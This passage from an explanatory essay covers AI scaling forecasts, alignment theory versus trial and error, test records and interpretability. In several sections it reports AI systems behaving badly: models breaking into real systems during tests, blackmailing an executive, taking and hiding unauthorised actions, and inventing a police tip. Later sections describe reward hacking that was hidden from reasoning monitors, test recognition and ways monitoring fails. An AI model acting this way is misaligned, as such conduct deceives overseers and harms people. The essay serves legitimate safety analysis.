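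Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But companies then use reinforcement learning to make their models better at such things as solving problems and writing working code. The loss takes no account of this. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives the figures he used for OpenAI's models, along with their scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

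| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Epoch AI, the research group that designed the original index, reports in *ai capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as it had before, around the time companies turned to reinforcement learning. Yet OpenAI's loss was about the same for GPT-5.2 as for GPT-4, almost three years earlier, so tracking only the loss would have missed most of the progress in between.

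凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports two further objections from Kaplan. A company could avoid the limit, with almost no downside, by changing its training so that the loss looks worse but the model is just as capable. A limit on pretraining alone would also encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. He wants companies to track the abilities of the finished model, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

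The two scientists agree more than this exchange suggests. Pachocki had listed most of the weaknesses himself, including that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, and he too wanted other measurements alongside it. Kaplan's table is still a strong argument against giving perplexity the main role, because it shows a limit failing on existing models.

### How far to extend a smooth curve

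OpenAI's figures also show how easily people can confuse a scaling law with a trend over time. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Going from GPT-4o's 0.904 to 0.76 would have taken six and a half years at the old rate and takes eleven months at the new one. Scaling laws relate loss to model size, data and computing, not to dates, so this change doesn't contradict them. Pachocki attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing. A forecast by date depends on what companies decide to do, and four years of steady decline did not indicate that they would do more.

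Even a forecast based on size becomes doubtful far from the data it was fitted to. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues recovered Hoffmann's losses from a published graph and refitted the same formula. Their floor for the loss was 1.82 instead of 1.69, and the other four numbers also changed. For a model like Gopher, the predicted losses from the two versions differ by less than 0.01. For a model with 10 trillion weights and 200 trillion tokens, the predicted losses are 1.75 and 1.84. That gap is larger than the avoidable loss such a model would have left under either version, so they lead to different conclusions about whether going further could ever be worth the money.

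A developer who trains the next model by the same method, with ten or a hundred times as much computing power, has good reason to expect a loss close to the curve and can act on that without a theory. Results from earlier models are less useful if the developer changes the method, reuses text or adds a new stage of training, because those models were trained without these changes. The earlier results also don't show at what loss a model becomes dangerous, so anyone who sets such a limit will have to justify it with evidence about what models do.

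## Whether AI can be made safe without a full theory

Developers who can't predict what a model will do can still test it, watch it in use and correct the faults they find. Some AI researchers expect these methods to keep far more capable systems under control. Others expect them to work only until a system is too powerful for anyone to correct after a failure.

### Aiming at the Moon

In 2016 Nate Soares was running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studied the mathematics of reasoning agents. In *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* (Soares, 2016), he imagined people who had learned to fly without discovering calculus or the laws of planetary motion. With enough money and persistence, they might get a rocket into space by trial and error. They still wouldn't know how to reach the Moon, because they could build stronger engines without learning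 where to point them. Soares compared this missing knowledge to alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend.

Pointing the rocket straight at the Moon fails badly. The Moon moves at about one kilometre per second, so it travels about 265,000 kilometres, or 76 times its own width, during a three-day flight. Gravity also bends the rocket's path. Soares was concerned with the planning, not with whether a pilot might struggle to correct the course. If planners' best tools assume that rockets fly in straight lines, the path they think leads to the Moon will take the rocket far off course.

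He suggested starting with an easier problem, which Newton had also considered. Suppose the Earth is a perfect sphere with no air, and someone fires a cannonball horizontally. How fast must it go to stay up? In its first second the ball falls 4.9 metres. Over a distance d, the Earth's surface curves away by about

d²/2R

where R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometres. For d = 7.9 kilometres this also comes to 4.9 metres. A ball moving at 7.9 kilometres per second therefore falls just as fast as the ground curves away, and it never lands. Nobody fires rockets out of cannons, and the sum leaves out wind, fuel and explosions. But Soares argued that people who couldn't do it weren't ready to plan a Moon landing.

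He thought that making AI safe required some theory, but not a complete one. "We don't need a perfect understanding of gravity," he wrote in a note, and he argued that a space programme need not wait for physicists to reconcile gravity with quantum mechanics. His first goal for AI was similarly limited. He asked whether anyone with an extremely powerful computer, an automated factory and plenty of money could write a program that reliably pursued one simple aim, such as making as much diamond as possible.

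MIRI chose logical uncertainty as one of its topics. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. The millionth digit of π either is 7 or isn't, so a perfect reasoner would give 7 a probability of 1 or 0. A real reasoner that hasn't calculated the digit should give it about 1/10, but the standard theory doesn't cover that answer. Soares worried that the best theories of rational agents described agents nobody could build, and so couldn't help anyone check the ones people do build.

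Eliezer Yudkowsky turned the analogy into a dialogue, *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018). Beth works for the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, and Alfonso doesn't see how her imaginary cannonballs relate to real spacecraft. She answers that nobody yet knows where to point a rocket so that it reaches the Moon, and that she studies cannonballs because she is still confused about much simpler cases.

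The dialogue makes MIRI's view easy to understand, but it can't show that AI resembles rocketry. Readers know that Beth's missing theory exists, because Newton found it. Ngo and others disputed whether intelligence has a comparable theory, in a debate over "realism about rationality". Soares admitted that early researchers would also have had trouble telling gravitation from dead ends such as the aether.

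Reaching the Moon also took more than theory. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* accepts that Newtonian mechanics was very useful but points out that many other problems were at least as hard. In January 1959 the Soviet probe Luna 1 missed the Moon by about 6,000 kilometres because its engine shut down at the wrong time. Its designers understood the orbital theory they needed to aim it, but they had to correct this fault before Luna 2 hit the Moon that September.

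MIRI's own programme produced some theory, but not the kind that developers could use. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published a method for giving sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. It was a real advance on logical uncertainty, but it is far too slow to run. By 2024 MIRI had moved its main effort to policy and public warnings because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. This history counts against relying on the necessary theory to arrive before powerful AI, though it doesn't refute the argument that theory is necessary.

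### One chance to get it right

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares rely less on missing mathematics. They argue that developers grow AI systems through training rather than designing their inner workings, so a system may end up with aims that only resemble the intended ones. They compare training to evolution. People evolved a taste for sweet things because sugar provides energy, then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost none. Sucralose would have been hard to predict from the pressures that shaped our ancestors.

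Such a mismatch would be an ordinary fault if people could always correct it. Yudkowsky and Soares divide the history of AI into the time before a system can overpower humanity and the time after. They argue that developers have to do all their testing before, but their methods have to work after, and if those methods fail, nobody will be left to improve them. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can't repair once it has left. They want governments to stop the development of more powerful AI altogether, which goes well beyond asking for more theory.

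Experience with space probes also suggests that theory might not be enough. NASA understood the physics of spaceflight but still lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999, because one team's software reported thruster impulse in pound-force seconds and another team's expected newton-seconds, which differ by a factor of about 4.45. If developers really have only one chance with powerful AI, they will need a theory and will also have to avoid nearly all ordinary mistakes.

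Much of the argument therefore depends on whether there will be a sharp break between weaker and more powerful systems, and on how much people can learn from the weaker ones. Defenders of trial and error mostly dispute the argument on these two points.

### Starting from the systems people build

In *Prosaic AI alignment* (2016), Paul Christiano made an early case for working on alignment without waiting for a theory of intelligence. He thought people might build human-level AI with roughly the methods they already had, without discovering anything fundamental about intelligence. In that case, researchers who waited for a theory would face powerful systems with no way to align them. He argued that they should instead try to align the kind of system that current methods produce, and that they could start immediately because they could run experiments. He didn't claim this would be easy, but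 he thought that if it turned out to be impossible, knowing that would help developers agree to hold back.

The next year Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues published a method that became central to ChatGPT, reinforcement learning from human feedback. A person watches two short clips of a system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second network learns to give each clip a score that predicts these choices, according to

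chance of preferring A = 1/(1 + e^(b − a))

where a and b are the scores of the two clips. If A's score is higher by 1, the person should choose it 73 per cent of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88 per cent. The system then trains to get high scores. With about 900 such choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip. Nobody had to write down what a good backflip is.

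The same project also showed how the method can go wrong. A robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be grasping it. Training had rewarded what looked good to the person choosing, which was close to what the researchers wanted in most cases but systematically different in others. The researchers noticed the problem and added lines to the picture that made depth easier to judge. Trial and error worked well here, but it required someone who could tell that the hand was empty.

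By 2026 some researchers thought the experimental approach had made alignment much less frightening. In *No, alignment isn't solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had left his job in AI safety, told Transformer that models learn human values fairly well from human writing. He also argued that people can fail many times and learn from each failure, because training is too expensive and progress too smooth for any single new model to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Leike, who now leads a team at Anthropic, similarly argued that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models.

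The evidence for smooth progress is mixed. A model's loss falls smoothly as developers increase computing power, but nobody has been able to predict which abilities will appear at a given loss. In 2023 Leike and Ilya Sutskever wrote that existing techniques would not work for superintelligence, because people can't reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, Leike still doesn't think the field is ready to align such systems. He hopes instead to build a model that matches people at alignment research and that they can trust to continue the work. Deciding whether to trust it is also an alignment problem, but he considers it a much easier one.

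The blogger Nicholas Decker offers aviation as a model. He argues that there is no grand theory of why aircraft crash. When an engine fails from metal fatigue, regulators require inspections, and then engineers deal with the next problem. He expects AI to be the same, however advanced it becomes. Decker underrates how much theory aviation has. Engineers know how stress and repeated loading crack metal, which helps them decide what to inspect and how often. Nguyen contrasted AI with aeronautics for this reason.

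Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell* gives a different argument against the comparison. In the story, Decker is a slave of slow, dim demons who beat him when he makes mistakes or tries to escape, and after a while he does neither. Pleased with his work, about ten thousand demons plan to make ten million human slaves, give them superhuman strength and let them into the source of the demons' own power. The demons have corrected every fault they noticed, but they have only seen how a slave behaves when he can't defeat them, and their plan would make it possible for the slaves to do so.

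The story is convincing about how much the demons' evidence is worth, but it assumes that the slave has wishes that predate his training. Aircraft have no such wishes, and whether AI models do is part of the dispute. Garriga-Alonso thinks that what models absorb from human writing is mostly good. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic takes a position in between in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub 2025). He thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

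Christiano has become more worried too. In his 2026 Hinton Lectures, which 80,000 Hours published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he estimates that if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly even. He argues that training produces models that pursue high scores, and that penalties for cheating sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. Although he made the case for prosaic work, he doesn't regard it as a substitute for theory. He now leads the Alignment Research Center, which is developing a theoretical backup in case today's methods fail completely.

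### What a clean record proves

All this makes it important to know how much a good record is worth. Suppose a model fails with some unknown probability p each time it does a task, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves reasonably plausible, set this chance to 5 per cent:

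(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. Therefore

p ≈ 3/n

By the statisticians' rule of three, after n trials without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, meaning that a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. For 10,000 trials without a failure, the limit is about 0.03 per cent.

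| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures this would allow in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

This is strong evidence for many purposes. If someone checks a model's letters before they go out, 300 bad letters in a million may be acceptable. But the evidence is weak when a system does billions of tasks and a failure must not happen even once, because developers would need billions of clean trials to bring the upper limit on the failure rate low enough.

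The calculation also depends on the trials being independent. If a developer writes 100 scenarios and runs each 100 times, there are 10,000 runs, but a weakness that occurs only in certain kinds of scenario has had only 100 chances to appear. The limit for that sort of weakness is closer to 3 per cent.

An even bigger assumption is that future cases will resemble past ones. Suppose a model fails one time in ten under a certain condition. That condition occurs in one test case in 100,000, but in one real case in 100, because real users do things that the testers didn't think of. In 10,000 tests the developer should expect 0.01 failures, so the model has a 99 per cent chance of a perfect score. In use it will fail on average once in every 1,000 tasks, more than three times the limit that the rule of three gave, because the tests didn't represent real use. Similarly, naval doctors' long record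 of preventing scurvy with lemon juice didn't predict what would happen with limes.

An AI system's measured failure rate can depend heavily on which trials are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it on the open internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, but most of those transcripts came from other kinds of work. Anthropic had found the first three incidents among about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. That is one in 47,000,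 a rate some 2,500 times higher. The first figure is useful to someone asking how often such incidents have happened, and the second to someone about to run another hacking test, but neither is the model's true failure rate.

Developers also learn from published tests, which makes later results harder to interpret. In a 2025 experiment set in fictional companies, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs of one scenario. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) reports that several later Claude models never did so on the original test. Anthropic warned that these models might have known about the test beforehand and that passing it didn't guarantee safety elsewhere. In a different simulation, another company's model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, took unauthorised action in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11. In an exercise on real websites,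 Claude Haiku 4.5 invented a tip about an unsolved murder and sent it to the police through an online form. Its instructions prohibited several sensitive actions, but nobody had thought to include submitting forms.

Some models can also tell when they are being tested, which makes their past behaviour a less reliable guide to their future behaviour. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass any number of tests and still behave badly in use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reasoned about what a test was for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one would fear. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in use. These findings offer some reassurance, but they are also observed regularities, and OpenAI still treats how well its measurements carry over to unfamiliar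 situations as a central research question.

More testing alone can't show whether a model will behave safely in cases developers haven't seen. They can make tests more realistic or monitor real use, and both reduce the gap between the cases they have seen and those they haven't. To know how the model will behave in the remaining cases, they need some explanation of why it behaves as it does.

### A rule about written reasoning

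Developers have a few safety rules that experiments support but no full theory explains. One concerns the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which people can read and sometimes use to catch a model planning to cheat. Many researchers advise against training models not to write such plans. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model trained this way learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating.

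Google has since repeated the experiment by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking also applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly, for example by tampering with the program that checks the answer. Over the run, the model used 61 per cent fewer words connected with hacking, but the share of hacks it carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

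According to the model's safety card, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common. If the number of hacks rose at the same rate, 1,000 hacks at the start became 1,260, and the silent ones rose from 112 to about 459. Someone who judged only by the model's language would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half.

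Google also did a similar run in which the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning. The model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. But this was one small run, and not part of building any model that Google released. Together with OpenAI's earlier result, it is decent support for the rule that developers shouldn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and Google gives it as a reason for following that rule.

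The rule makes sense because training lowers whatever it penalises by the easiest route, and a model can often change its words more easily than its behaviour. This is enough to act on, but it leaves open how much pressure is harmless and whether training on the final answers slowly affects the reasoning as well. Following the rule also doesn't guarantee that the reasoning will stay informative. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro could control what it wrote in its reasoning better than any current model can, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because there was no test for it yet.

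### METR's review of a safety argument

A developer deciding whether to release or use a model has to combine many pieces of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a series of claims about models that might have harmful aims, including that they are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment affecting most of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The company bases the second claim on experience with earlier Anthropic models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an examination of how it trained these particular models, and direct tests. It lists as limitations that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

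This argument relies on a good record, supplemented by tests and knowledge of the training process. It doesn't derive a model's aims from its weights or training data. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed it for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

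METR's review was fairly brief and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing the review, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. A reviewer with that little access can more easily find weaknesses in an argument than determine whether the models are dangerous.

METR's reason matters for trial and error. If a model is safe because it can't do much harm, it will stop being safe as its abilities grow, and its clean record won't show that its successors are safe. Models may reach that point soon. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which it agreed that catastrophic risk was low for the models that existed on 15 July. It also found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for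 AI that speeds up AI research.

Anthropic's case rests partly on the models' good behaviour and partly on monitoring them and limiting what they can do. Several imperfect safeguards can be very strong together. Three that each miss one attempt in 100 would let through only one in a million if their failures were unrelated. But if one attempt in 1,000 is of a kind that none of them can catch, perhaps because all three rely on the same written reasoning, then about one in 1,000 gets through, roughly a thousand times as many as if the failures were unrelated. Wimsatt's condition that the methods must really be independent applies here too, and independence is hard to check when the failures are ones nobody has seen.

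Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because auditors have no settled methods to apply. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. She notes that after the incidents of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to work on safety. A delay of this kind gives some protection even to people who don't know exactly what will go wrong, as the extra stiffness that designers left out of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge would have done.

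### Interpretability and its aims

Interpretability researchers are trying to supply the missing account by looking inside the networks. In 2025, Amodei hoped they would learn to find a model's faults this way before models became much more powerful. The work is difficult because a single unit seldom has a single meaning. One reason is superposition, in which a network can store more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in small networks in 2022.

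Two units can hold three features. French text produces the activity (1, 0), legal text (−0.5, 0.87) and a question (−0.5, −0.87), so the three directions are equally spaced around a circle. Multiplying the activity by a feature's direction, number by number, and adding the results gives a reading for that feature. French text alone gives 1 for French and −0.5 for each of the others, so a feature counts as present if its reading is above zero. A French legal text produces (0.5, 0.87), which gives 0.5 for French, 0.5 for legal and −1 for a question, so the readings are still correct. But if all three features are present, the activities cancel to (0, 0), the same as if none were. The scheme works only because most features are absent most of the time.

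To undo this mixing, researchers train a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It learns a large collection of directions and rebuilds each pattern of activity from only a few of them, by minimising

rebuilding error + λ × total strength of the directions used

where λ (lambda) sets how strongly the training favours using few directions. Many of the directions turn out to have meanings that people can recognise. For a while this seemed a promising route to a full description of a model.

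In March 2025 Lewis Smith, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported disappointing results from using sparse autoencoders to detect requests with harmful intent. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the network's activity fitted to labelled examples, did better, especially on kinds of request that hadn't been among the examples. That December Nanda, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering for work aimed directly at practical problems, with experiments to measure whether each method helps. A linear probe resembles tallying in that it can predict well without explaining how the network uses the information.

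Leo Gao of OpenAI answered within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He thought reports that the ambitious programme had failed were exaggerated, and that its aim of fully understanding networks was still worth pursuing. His group had just published some evidence from small language models trained with almost all the weights fixed at zero, which leaves few connections to trace. In one model they could follow how it closes a quotation in computer code. Part of the network detects a quotation mark, another part distinguishes single marks from double ones, and a later step copies the right kind to the end. The drawback was that such models need a hundred to a thousand times as much computing as ordinary ones of the same ability.

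Nick Cammarata's career shows both the appeal of the ambitious aim and the doubts about it. At OpenAI, he and colleagues worked out how part of an image network detects curves, and in 2021 they set the weights of an artificial version by hand to check their understanding. This was a very strong test of the explanation, but it covered only a small part of one network. Cammarata has since moved to Goodfire, an interpretability company. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in his recent work while the two companies discussed an acquisition or partnership. Not everyone else in the field is persuaded, as the headline indicates. Altman's interest is not evidence either way. Better evidence would be a correct prediction, made from a large model's internal workings alone, of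 how it will behave in an untried situation.

In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, the other leading company team, changed course as well. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully by breaking them into parts. It now favours work likely to improve safety at once or within 6 to 18 months, because a complete account had proved difficult and the need for partial ones had become urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Investigators also want to know what a model was "thinking" when it broke into a real system or tried to cover up something forbidden.

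The rule about written reasoning may lose much of its value even if every developer obeys it, because models write less of their reasoning down. Anthropic's team has had more success at translating internal activity into ordinary text, and the company already uses monitors based on such tools. Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

The pragmatic teams have good reasons for their choice. A monitor that catches some bad behaviour this year is more useful to a developer now than an unfinished theory, and its mistakes may show researchers what to explain next. But researchers can measure a monitor's accuracy only on bad behaviour they already know how to produce or recognise, so they are again assuming that new cases will resemble old ones. Gao's ambitious programme could in principle do better on failures that nobody has foreseen, though so far it has complete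 explanations only for small pieces of behaviour. Developers may also be tempted to train models until the internal monitors stop raising alarms. Google's accident with written reasoning is a reason to expect that some of the bad behaviour would then continue undetected.
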